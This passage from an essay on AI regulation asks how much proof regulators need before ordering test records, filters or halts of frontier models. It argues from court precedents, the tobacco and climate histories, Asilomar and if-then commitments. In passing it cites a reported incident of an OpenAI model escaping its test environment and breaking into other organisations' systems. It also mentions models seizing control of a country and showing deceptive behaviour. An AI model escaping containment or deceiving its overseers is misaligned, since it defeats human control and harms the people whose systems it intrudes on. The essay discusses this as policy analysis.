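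Courts have also objected to false precision. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation. The Commission had calculated the cancer risk largely from one experiment on 240 rats, and the court noted that 20 more or fewer rats with tumours would have changed the estimate drastically. If an AI regulator based a rule on a precise probability of catastrophe calculated from one benchmark, a court should strike that rule down too.

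The precedent most generous to extrapolation is *Alaska Oil & Gas Ass'n v. Pritzker* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case about a population of Pacific bearded seals. The National Marine Fisheries Service listed the seals as threatened because climate models projected that they would lose the sea ice they depend on over shallow water, leaving them endangered by 2095. A district court rejected the listing, but Judge Paez's opinion for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and held the listing reasonable. According to Holland & Knight (2016), the listing extended the "foreseeable future" almost 50 years beyond any earlier one. Almy notes in *Alaska Oil & Gas Association v. Pritzker* that the court also refused to require highly specific data about how climate change would affect the seals.

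*Pritzker* helps an AI regulator whose forecast is clear about direction but vague about dates. But climate scientists know why greenhouse gases melt ice, and biologists know why the seals need it. AI forecasters have no comparable explanation of how a lower training loss would lead to a pandemic. AI forecasts also go out of date much faster. A listing can be hard to undo, as when the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the Service's refusal to pursue Alaska's petition to remove another Arctic seal from the list. An AI rule based on a forecast should instead lapse unless the regulator updates the forecast with results from new models.

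### What to ask of a forecast

A useful forecast specifies the ability, the date and the range of error. The range can matter more than the central estimate. Suppose a law treats a 40-hour horizon on hacking tasks as dangerous, and a forecaster expects the next model to reach 24 hours. If the forecaster is 95% sure that this estimate is within a factor of two, the model has about a 7% chance of crossing the line. If the forecaster is 95% sure only that it is within a factor of four, the chance is about 24%. (Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) A regulator with a break-even point of 2% might act in either case, but not one who has to show that the model will more likely than not cross the line.

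Greater uncertainty makes the danger more likely here, which gives worried forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. Regulators should therefore check the method on models that the forecaster didn't use to build it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes such a check, which fits the trend only to models released before a certain date and tests it on later ones. If a forecaster gives 95% ranges, about 19 in 20 of the later results should fall inside them. The paper also states that its ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, and regulators should expect every forecaster to disclose what their ranges omit.

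The forecaster should also explain why the trend will continue and what could stop it. For hacking, the explanation is that developers can train models on attacks that a computer checks automatically. For new pathogens, each check requires slow laboratory work, so a regulator should give the same upward curve less weight. There are no scores to extend for the ability to seize control of a country, so a curve for that ability is only its author's opinion, and a regulator should weigh it as expert testimony.

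## How much weight should historical analogy carry?

Regulators should treat a historical analogy mainly as a reason to get better evidence. History can show that a kind of mistake happens, and sometimes suggests how to avoid it, but it can't show that a particular AI model will be able to do something dangerous. The precedents people cite most, tobacco and fossil fuels, concern harm that was already under way. They are better evidence that companies play down risks than that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some feared harms never arrived, as with genetic engineering in the 1970s, and nobody has a reliable count of how often that happens.

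### What an analogy can prove

A single precedent can prove that something is possible. Challenger exploded after nine successful flights, which proved that a record of success doesn't make a technology safe, and nobody has to prove that again for AI. Several precedents together can suggest a base rate, such as how often feared epidemics arrive. Precedents can also suggest a remedy, since a rule that worked in one industry may work in another. But even if every chemical company had hidden a poison, a regulator would still have to test the next chemical to find out whether it was toxic.

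The California Report on frontier AI (Bommasani and colleagues) defends acting before harm occurs by noting that people can predict a nuclear weapon's enormous damage without seeing one explode. That is true, but the prediction comes from physics rather than history. By 1945 physicists understood chain reactions and had measured them in laboratories, whereas earlier bombs would have been a poor guide to the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model could take over a country.

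Estimating a base rate requires many similar cases, but people often rely on very few. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, describes why officials expected a pandemic. Major epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in about 1977. Dangerous strains also seemed to return after sixty or seventy years, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, and the government suspended the programme because some of the roughly 40 million people vaccinated had developed a rare nerve disease.

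The eleven-year cycle rested on only two intervals. By the formula used earlier for failed tests, a pattern that held both times could still fail up to 78% of the time.

Ford's decision was still defensible. He asked Congress for $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of such a loss, the break-even probability was about 7%, and weak historical evidence can be enough to clear a bar that low. The better criticism is that officials barely discussed a suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer. (The objection was that distributing it would take too long.)

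The flu experts had earlier flu epidemics to study. No AI catastrophe has happened, so any base rate for one has to come from other technologies, and someone has to choose which. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies and framings, including comparisons of AI to electricity, nuclear weapons, a brain, an alien and a parrot. The comparison to electricity draws attention to AI's economic uses, and the one to nuclear weapons to rivalry between states and the spread of the technology.

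Maas warns that choosing one analogy hides the others, and that an analogy can miss an important feature of the technology. For example, publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, because they can fix it. People who apply this to AI research may forget that AI can also exploit weaknesses in society, which may be slow or impossible to fix. Maas still doesn't want policymakers to give up analogies, which they probably couldn't do.

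Metaphors also have a limited effect. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were keener on tough policing than those who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups preferred it. A regulator who hears that AI is the new electricity should ask for the best competing comparison before deciding.

### Tobacco

Casper and colleagues use tobacco to show how an industry can delay regulation by asking for more evidence. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence".

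The historical record supports them. In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. A chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research in 1953 and reported internally that it tended to confirm the link. In January 1954, the tobacco companies claimed in newspaper advertisements that there was no proof. In 1958, British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories and found that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The Surgeon General said so officially in 1964, so the government had already published reasonably positive evidence when the doctor asked Congress for it.

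American lung cancer deaths rose from about 18,000 in 1950 to 41,000 in 1962. Scientists studying tobacco had to explain deaths that had already happened, whereas a regulator facing an unobserved AI capability has to predict something that hasn't. The tobacco case shows that it is wrong to keep demanding evidence after good evidence has arrived, but it is much less helpful for deciding what to do before then.

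An industry's demand for more evidence is a poor sign that its product is dangerous, because companies with safe products make the same demand. The makers of saccharin, for example, correctly said the case against it was too weak. Suppose companies ask for more evidence 95% of the time when a product is dangerous and 90% of the time when it isn't. A regulator who initially saw a 5% chance of danger should then raise that estimate to only about 5.3% after such a request.

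The California Report draws a different lesson, that governments should make companies disclose what they know and have outsiders check it. But secrecy was only part of the problem with tobacco. Independent scientists published the decisive studies, and a third of American adults still smoked in 1980. The companies' lobbying and the addictiveness of nicotine probably did more than secrecy to keep people smoking.

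Compulsory disclosure makes more sense for AI than for tobacco. Independent scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but they can't test a model that its developer hasn't released.

### Fossil fuels

Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the warming long before they could clearly detect it. Bommasani and colleagues say that oil companies predicted it accurately in private while stressing uncertainty in public. They cite a 1968 Stanford Research Institute report, commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, that warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the petroleum institute published a booklet that played down such dangers, six months after its own task force heard that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

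The broad account is right, but some details are wrong. The 1968 report described a 25% rise in carbon dioxide levels by 2000 as realistic, but the actual rise was about 14%. The California Report also says that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled warming with "63%-83% accuracy", but the original study found that 63% to 83% of the company's projections were consistent with the warming that followed. Most of that research began in the late 1970s, not the 1960s.

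Like the oil companies, the government knew the main prediction. White House science advisers publicly warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, before the Stanford report existed. Compulsory disclosure alone would therefore not have made the government act.

Casper and his co-authors quote the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Singer had a point about the observations, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said that same year that unequivocal detection of the human effect was unlikely for a decade or more. But it was already certain that human emissions would cause additional warming. A regulator who refused to act until the effect was observed would have ignored a very good prediction.

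Climate change is probably the best historical precedent for acting on an AI capability not yet observed, but the analogy works only if the AI prediction is comparably well supported. Climate scientists knew from nineteenth-century physics that carbon dioxide traps heat, and they had measured its rise in the atmosphere every year since 1958, so the cause of the harm was already visible. Forecasts of better hacking come fairly close to that standard, unlike forecasts that a model will seize control of a country.

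### The worm and the seat belt

The California Report's third long example is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He reportedly wanted only to count the computers on the network, but within a day his program had compromised 5% to 10% of them, and he couldn't stop it. Researchers had warned about weak security for years. The California Report concludes that safety is much easier to build in early than to add later.

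The report wrongly calls the Morris worm the world's first computer worm. Researchers at Xerox had experimented with worms on their own network and published an account in 1982, six years before the Morris worm. They left one worm running overnight, it malfunctioned, and the next morning they found crashed machines all over the building. The correct history makes the example more useful, because a small laboratory accident had already shown what could go wrong. AI developers' tests could provide the same kind of warning.

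The report's shorter examples of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts show that an industry can do well under regulation. The federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, and they have since saved thousands of lives a year without ruining carmakers. But regulators could count crash deaths and improve building codes after buildings failed, and they can't use the same trial and error for a disaster that must never happen even once.

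Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies are more open about safety than tobacco or oil companies were. The report says it isn't suggesting that the three industries have the same motives. A bigger weakness is that the warnings came true in all three of its long examples, so a regulator who read only those would conclude that warnings usually come true.

### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

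In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest work, although it had not hurt anyone and there was no proof that it would.

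About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. It began relaxing them substantially within three years, and no epidemic followed.

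Either the precautions prevented outbreaks or there was little danger to begin with, and two facts point strongly to the second. NIH scientists tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and giving them to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself and usually didn't infect the mice. There were also no outbreaks after NIH relaxed its strict rules, even though many more laboratories were doing the work by then. That evidence is imperfect because NIH relaxed the rules first for the experiments that looked safest.

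The scientists' general fear of recombinant DNA was mostly mistaken, but they would have been right to fear particular experiments on particular viruses. In 2001, Australian researchers added a single gene to mousepox, a virus that infects mice, and found that it could now kill mice that were naturally resistant and even some that they had vaccinated. People who worry about AI should likewise try to be specific about what they fear.

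Asilomar, often cited as a triumph of precaution, was probably closer to a false alarm that did little harm. It delayed some cancer research for a few years, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it. But the pause was short, and the scientists used it to find out whether their concerns were justified, which Ford's vaccination programme didn't allow.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

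If false alarms were common, regulators would have a good reason to demand strong evidence before acting. To find out how common they are, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which somebody claimed that regulators had overreacted to a health or environmental danger. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken measures to reduce a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't there.

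| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The jury is still out | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, the refusal to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that was much milder than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them shouldn't prevent precaution.

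The share of false alarms depends heavily on the study's standard of proof. A case counts as a false alarm only if it is at least 67% certain that there was no danger, so doubtful cases are not counted as false alarms. If the 32 unresolved cases are left out, 4 of the 32 cases with a clear answer were false alarms, or 12.5%. If all the unresolved dangers turned out not to exist, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. A regulator can't determine from the study which of these figures is closer to the truth.

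In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, he objected that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as if they were true. At least one verdict in the 2013 list supports him, since the list counts the flavouring MSG as a real risk although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that their judgements are partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could check it.

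The definition also leaves out the most common complaint about regulation, that it costs far too much for the danger it removes. A ban can be a mistake under the break-even formula even if the danger is real, but such a ban would not count as a false alarm under the study's definition.

The sample is also limited to cases that somebody had already complained about, most of them taken from a handful of books and articles. Recombinant DNA isn't on the list, although the 1976 guidelines might well qualify. More importantly, Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may be rare partly because regulators have worked hard to avoid them. If so, the low number is partly a result of demanding strong evidence, and it isn't evidence that regulators would be right as often if they demanded less.

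The study does establish that many of the famous "false alarms" on critics' lists were real hazards, including acid rain, the ozone hole and PCBs. So when someone compares AI fears to past scares that came to nothing, a regulator should ask which scares they mean.

### Borrowing the courts' test

In American product liability cases, injured people often want to tell the jury about earlier accidents with the same product. Judges allow this only if the accidents were "substantially similar", and how similar they have to be depends on what the evidence is meant to prove.

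Reginald Exum, 19 and new at Wendy's, was burned when his asthma inhaler fell into a pan of hot grease and exploded. He said that the fryer was dangerous because workers had to filter the grease through open pans. He had files on about 15 other young workers burned while filtering grease, but the trial judge excluded them, mostly because those workers hadn't dropped anything into it. In *Exum v. General Electric Co.*, Judge Mikva (1987) held that this was a mistake because the accidents all involved the relevant danger, open pans of hot grease.

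Mikva explained that evidence of an earlier accident needs "a high degree of similarity" when it is offered to prove that a product is dangerous. Less similarity is needed to prove notice, meaning that the maker had reason to know of a problem. For that purpose, the earlier accident only has to be of a kind that should have warned the maker. In *Wells et al v. Robinson Helicopter Co., Inc* (2015), a helicopter crash case in the Southern District of Mississippi, the judge called this lower test "reasonable similarity".

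Whoever offers the comparison has to justify it. In *Godfrey v. Precision*, a Florida case about an aircraft engine, the court applied this rule to a list of incidents that mostly involved a larger engine from another manufacturer, with a different carburettor. But the accidents don't have to match exactly. In the Tenth Circuit's *Enfield v. A.B. Chance Company* (1999), the boom of a truck used to remove utility poles had broken off, and the court accepted evidence of six earlier accidents involving the same parts. It said any remaining differences affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether the jury could hear it.

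Courts wouldn't apply this rule to a regulator's use of history, but it is a good discipline. Regulators could apply it, for example, to the claim that frontier AI is like tobacco.

| Point of comparison | Cigarettes | Frontier AI | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the evidence | Companies had some, but outsiders did the main studies | Before release, developers have nearly all of it | Yes, and the problem is worse for AI |
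| Reason to play down danger | Sales | Sales, and fear of a government order | Yes |
| What companies said | They denied what their own scientists believed | Several publish worrying test results | Only partly |
| Harm so far | Tens of thousands of deaths a year by the 1960s | No catastrophe | No |
| How the harm happens | Ordinary use over many years | Misuse, or a model escaping control | No |
| How fast the product changes | Slowly | New models every few months | No |

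The comparison with tobacco does not prove that AI is dangerous, because the two differ in how the product would hurt people and whether it has done so. But a regulator who knows what tobacco companies did should expect that an AI developer might withhold bad results, and has good reason to demand the test records, even though AI companies have so far been much more candid.

Under this test, an earlier model built by the same developer with similar methods is a better precedent than tobacco, because it is much more like the "same parts" in the *Enfield* case. The incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into other organisations' systems is stronger evidence about that model's successors than anything in the history of cigarettes. The developer may have fixed the problem since and should be able to say so, but it would then be arguing about differences between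 two of its own models, which it can test.

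## Should the standard rise with the severity of the measure?

A regulator should usually need more proof to halt an AI model than to demand its test records, because a halt is far more burdensome. But severity is only a rough guide, and a short halt that prevents a lot of harm can need less proof than a mild rule that prevents very little. American police, workplace and chemical laws already require more proof for harsher government action. AI companies tried a voluntary version, called if-then commitments. It produced some safeguards but worked badly for deciding when to stop, partly because the companies had named the dangerous abilities without saying how sure they had to be that a model had one.

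### What severity does to the break-even point

The earlier formula, C/(ehL), depends on the cost of a measure, C, and the share of the loss it averts, e. A harsher measure usually costs more, which raises the standard of proof, but it may also avert more harm, which lowers it. If halting a model costs ten times as much as filtering its answers and averts ten times as much harm, the standard is the same for both.

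Usually, though, costs grow faster than benefits as measures become more severe. A good filter might remove half the danger and leave the developer nearly all its sales. A halt would end those sales and remove, at most, the other half of the danger. A regulator should therefore compare a halt with the next most severe measure, which the EPA failed to do when it tried to ban asbestos.

### Stop, frisk and arrest

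In 1963, Cleveland detective Martin McFadden saw two men take turns walking past the same shop window, about a dozen times in all, and confer after each trip. A third man briefly joined them. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery. He asked their names, and when they mumbled something, he patted down one of them, Terry, and felt a pistol.

The trial judge thought McFadden clearly lacked probable cause for an arrest. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the search and Terry's conviction for carrying a concealed weapon. The decision established the reasonable suspicion standard, under which specific facts can justify a pat-down even when they don't justify an arrest. The search must also be limited to finding weapons. McFadden reached under the men's coats only where he had felt a gun, so he never reached under the third man's.

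The U.S. Supreme Court held that even a light measure such as a frisk needed a justification, though a weaker one than probable cause. It rejected the argument that the police should never use force on anyone without probable cause. It also rejected the argument that a frisk was too trivial for the Constitution to cover, calling it a "serious intrusion upon the sanctity of the person".

An AI law could copy both parts of this rule. If a developer's last model completed half the steps of making a pathogen, a regulator could use that specific fact to demand the next model's biological test results, but not to search the company's email about pricing.

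The survey of judges showed that neighbouring standards can be hard to tell apart in practice. A legislature that wants to require much more proof for a halt than for a test should therefore describe each standard in some detail.

### Emergency powers over factories and chemicals

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino cited workplace and chemical laws in defence of the leaked draft bill. Those laws support him on one point, since they generally require the government to ask a judge before it can shut anything down, but they also show what can go wrong.

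Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process can remove them. The Secretary of Labor can ask a federal court to keep workers away from such a danger. The court can issue an order before hearing from the employer, but that order lasts five days at most. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers at risk can sue to force the Secretary to do so.

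The ordinary process can take years, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) shows. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to climb onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. Several fell partly through it, and in June 1974 one fell to his death. The government ordered an immediate repair and proposed a $600 penalty. Whirlpool contested this, and nearly five years passed before a review commission upheld the order and gave the company another six months to comply.

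Less than two weeks after the death, a foreman told two men to work on the old screen. They refused and lost six hours' pay. The justices unanimously upheld a regulation protecting workers who refuse in such circumstances, because even the emergency procedure may be too slow to help a worker whose foreman is giving the order now. Congress had considered and rejected letting the Labor Department close dangerous workplaces itself.

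Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets the EPA ask a court to seize or recall a chemical that poses an imminent risk. A risk counts as imminent if serious or widespread injury is likely before the EPA could finish an ordinary rule. The Act now allows up to three years to evaluate a chemical and about two more to write the rule, so an injury expected in four years could in principle count as imminent, but only if it is likely. A similar standard for AI would help with a well-supported forecast about next year's model but not with a 10% chance of a pandemic.

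The EPA has hardly used this power. Walker and Eisenfeld (1994), in *How to Handle Difficult Chemicals*, blamed the agency's procedures more than the standard of proof. They thought the standard should be a preponderance of the evidence and "readily achievable". Walker was the EPA's enforcement counsel for the Act. An overworked senior official had to declare each emergency personally. The Justice Department then had up to 60 days to review the case, and it preferred cases it was sure to win. An AI agency with the same procedures could lose two months before a judge saw any evidence.

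Section 6 of the Act requires more of the EPA when a measure is more severe. The EPA can make a proposed restriction binding at once if serious harm is likely before the final rule takes effect. It can do this alone for a warning label or a limit on one use, but to prohibit a chemical's manufacture or sale, it must first win relief in court under section 7.

### If-then commitments

AI companies built their own graduated system, called if-then commitments, before any legislature did. Karnofsky (2024) describes these as promises that certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain capability, often called a tripwire, and that the company will delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

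The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the tripwire is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company with such a model may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. The commitment is appealing because people don't have to agree on a forecast to accept it. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the commitment will soon matter, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than some testing.

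The ideal test would give ordinary people the model and some equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can allow that. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably isn't a good adviser, but a good score proves much less. The Carnegie paper therefore proposes leaving a buffer by starting the protections when tests suggest that the capability is near.

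The commitments did change what companies built. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for biological and chemical requests. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, and one executive said unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. People still argue about what the company had promised. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that none of the Anthropic employees they talked to had said the pledge depended on other companies making it too. Mowshowitz thinks the company was right to admit that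 it wouldn't keep the promise rather than break it silently.

Anthropic's second reason, the ambiguous test results described earlier, matters more for regulators. The results were good enough evidence for filters at one company but made only a weak case for restrictions on a whole industry, as one would expect under a graduated standard. Anthropic had hoped that one event, a model crossing a threshold, would justify both the filters and the restrictions.

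A law would remove the worry about competitors, because it would bind them too. But the ambiguity would remain unless the law also specified how sure someone must be that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal rules seems likely to leave the same ambiguity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies its override of state law in far more detail than its thresholds or measurement methods.

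Vague tripwires also invite arguments after the fact. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI shows "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". Models have since done that, so the post concludes that companies should pause. But nobody had made these commitments, and the wording is so loose that a trivial lie in a test might count. Still, people seem to become less alarmed by a capability once it arrives, which is a good reason to settle the trigger and the standard of proof in advance.

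### An invented case

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer's next model will give serious help with a biological weapon. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The regulator has three pieces of evidence that the model will have this ability, which are a worried panel of experts, a rising trend in earlier models' scores, and a historical analogy. It judges that the panel's worry is twice as likely if the model will have the ability as if it won't, the rising trend three times as likely, and the analogy 1.1 times as likely.

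A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the regulator can multiply the odds by each likelihood ratio:

(1/19) × 2 × 3 × 1.1 ≈ 0.35

That is a probability of about 26%. The analogy contributes very little, since without it the figure would be 24%.

Now suppose that the experts were worried only because they had seen the trend. Their opinion then adds nothing, and the regulator should leave out the 2:

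(1/19) × 3 × 1.1 ≈ 0.17

The probability is now only about 15%. If the experts had partly independent reasons, it would be somewhere in between. A regulator can check how independent the reasons are by asking each expert for them, and ideally by getting each expert's estimate before showing them the graph. A biologist who has watched the current model coach a laboratory team, for example, has evidence that isn't in the graph.

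The regulator also needs to know what each measure costs. Suppose a model with the ability would have a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, for an expected loss of $20 billion. Each row below gives the extra cost and benefit of adding that measure to the ones above it. Records and tests prevent harm only if they lead someone to fix a problem sooner.

| Measure | Extra cost | Extra share of the loss averted | Probability needed |
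|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over existing test records | $2 million | 1% | 1% |
| Run new tests | $20 million | 5% | 2% |
| Add stronger filters and customer checks | $600 million | 50% | 6% |
| Halt the release for 45 days | $1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| Extend the halt to a year | $9 billion | 15% | Never justified |

The original 5% suspicion already justifies the records and the tests. At 15% the regulator should also require the filters, and at 26% it should halt the release for 45 days. Whether the model goes on sale therefore depends on whether the experts had independent reasons. Even certainty wouldn't justify the year-long halt, because the less severe measures would already have removed most of the danger.

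The law might not let the regulator do what these figures recommend:

- **A test order** under the chemical-testing standard needs only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for concern, which either figure should satisfy.
- **A duty on the developer** to show with 75% confidence that the ability is absent would let the regulator act at 26% but not at 15%.
- **A preponderance standard** would block every measure it applied to, at either figure. If it applied to the 45-day halt, the public would lose about $300 million on average at 26%.
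- **Clear and convincing evidence** is further out of reach still.

Suppose the model is tested and completes several steps of the task, a result five times as likely if it has the full ability. The 26% rises to 63%, which meets the preponderance standard, but the 15% rises only to 46%. If the model instead fails every attempt, in a test like the earlier one with a 20% chance of being blind, the figures fall to about 8% and 4%. The regulator should then keep the filters at 8% but drop them at 4%. A mistake about overlapping evidence can still change the decision after a good test, so the regulator should publish its calculation and let the developer challenge it.

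### Will light measures harden into heavy ones?

Developers have some reason to fear that a demand for records is only the beginning. When a power needs little proof, officials can use it on a great many people, as police stops show. The chief justice acknowledged in *Terry* that minority groups, particularly Black Americans, complained of wholesale harassment. New York police later made 4.4 million stops between 2004 and mid-2012. They frisked about half of the people they stopped and found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the city had violated people's constitutional rights.

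Some supporters of light AI rules do want heavier ones later. Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025, and by June 2026 Amodei was arguing that "the risks are clearly here" and that models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. The company has also promised to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that get stricter as the risk increases. Such a plan is no cause for alarm if each stricter policy needs its own evidence. So far American states have had the opposite problem. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, notes that the states' most ambitious bills failed.

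A more realistic danger is that testing never ends. If a developer can't release its model until the regulator has finished testing, a slow regulator can in effect halt the release with only enough evidence to justify a test. A deadline would prevent this. Once the developer had handed over what the regulator asked for, it could release the model after, say, 30 days unless the regulator had met the standard of proof for a halt.

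### What if the proof is thinnest when a halt is most urgent?

A stronger objection is that if the standard of proof rises strictly with severity, the regulator may be unable to justify the most useful measure in time. For example, a developer might announce on Monday that it will publish a model's weights on Friday, when the regulator has one alarming test result and no time to repeat the test.

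The five-day orders in workplace law are a good argument for requiring less proof for a very short halt than for a long one, because a short halt costs little. If a model's weights are about to become public, a short halt also preserves the regulator's chance to prevent a release that can't be undone. The law should grade measures by how much they cost and how easily they can be reversed. A five-day halt would then rank as less severe than a permanent filter, even though "halt" sounds more severe.

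But a short order only helps if someone can learn something before it ends. Five days is enough to repeat a hacking test but not to find out whether a model could seize control of a country, so the regulator would have no better evidence when the order expired. Because a graduated standard doesn't produce better evidence, a legislature has to decide in advance whether weak evidence of such capabilities is enough for a long restriction.

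### Can regulators get around the ladder?

A regulator that can't prove enough to justify a halt might impose a halt under another name, such as a certification requirement that no model can meet. In *Terry*, some people similarly argued that a stop wasn't a "seizure" and a frisk wasn't a "search". The justices rejected that argument and looked at what the officer had done. Judges reviewing an AI order should likewise ask how long the model will be off the market and how many customers will lose it.

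Regulators could also choose a weak measure because it is easy to defend. A graduated standard is sometimes meant to allow this, as when the evidence supports a filter but not a halt. The choice is a problem when the measure does nothing, because even a rule that imposes little burden is unjustified if it prevents no harm, however likely the harm is.

One option in Anthropic's June framework would let the agency seek remedies only for listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not based on its own view of the risk. This would make it harder for the agency to choose a measure because it is convenient, but would leave it unable to act if its own staff found a danger that the evaluator had missed. Requiring the agency to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough seems better.

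### Expiry dates and quick review

Temporary orders tend to last. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce renew a 90-day suspension, and four such periods would last nearly a year. Each renewal may seem minor by itself, but in the invented case, a regulator that kept renewing the 45-day halt would end up imposing the year-long halt that no evidence could justify. A judge should therefore consider how long the halt has already lasted, and require either new evidence or a good explanation of why none was available.

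Under U.S. chemical law, when the EPA made a proposed restriction binding at once, a company could originally demand a hearing within five days, and the agency had to confirm or revoke the rule within ten days after the hearing ended. Congress removed both deadlines in 2016. Under the U.S. Code, the EPA now only has to act "as expeditiously as possible", and because the proposed rule isn't "final", a company can't use the ordinary route to challenge it in court. An AI law should set fixed deadlines for the hearing and the decision, and the order should lapse if the agency misses them.

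Quick review must also cover cases where an agency does too little. The workers' right to sue under section 13 is a useful model. Employees of an AI company who knew about a dangerous result that the regulator had ignored could ask a judge to make the regulator explain why. The judge should check only whether the refusal to act was arbitrary, because otherwise any critic of AI who disagreed with the regulator could sue.

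### Paying for mistaken halts

A regulator that halts models whenever it sees a 26% chance of danger should expect about three in four halts to be needless. That can still be the right policy, but developers bear the cost of protecting the public, so there is a case for compensating them.

Private parties already face something like this. Someone who wins a preliminary injunction in federal court normally has to post money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, though the federal government is exempt.

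Compensation could also improve the evidence. A developer that expects to be paid for a needless delay has less reason to avoid informative tests. But compensation shifts the loss to taxpayers without reducing society's total loss from the halt, so it shouldn't change the standard of proof.

Pesticide law shows why the details of compensation matter. From 1972 the government had to compensate people who owned a pesticide that the EPA had suspended as an imminent hazard and then cancelled, so it was paying for bans that were probably right. Critics thought the expense discouraged the EPA from acting, and in 1988 Congress largely ended the automatic payments to manufacturers. The government should compensate an AI developer for a halted model only if the developer handed over its records promptly and later testing gives good reason to think the model was safe. The money should come from the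 Treasury, so that the agency doesn't have to choose between halting a dangerous model and paying its staff.
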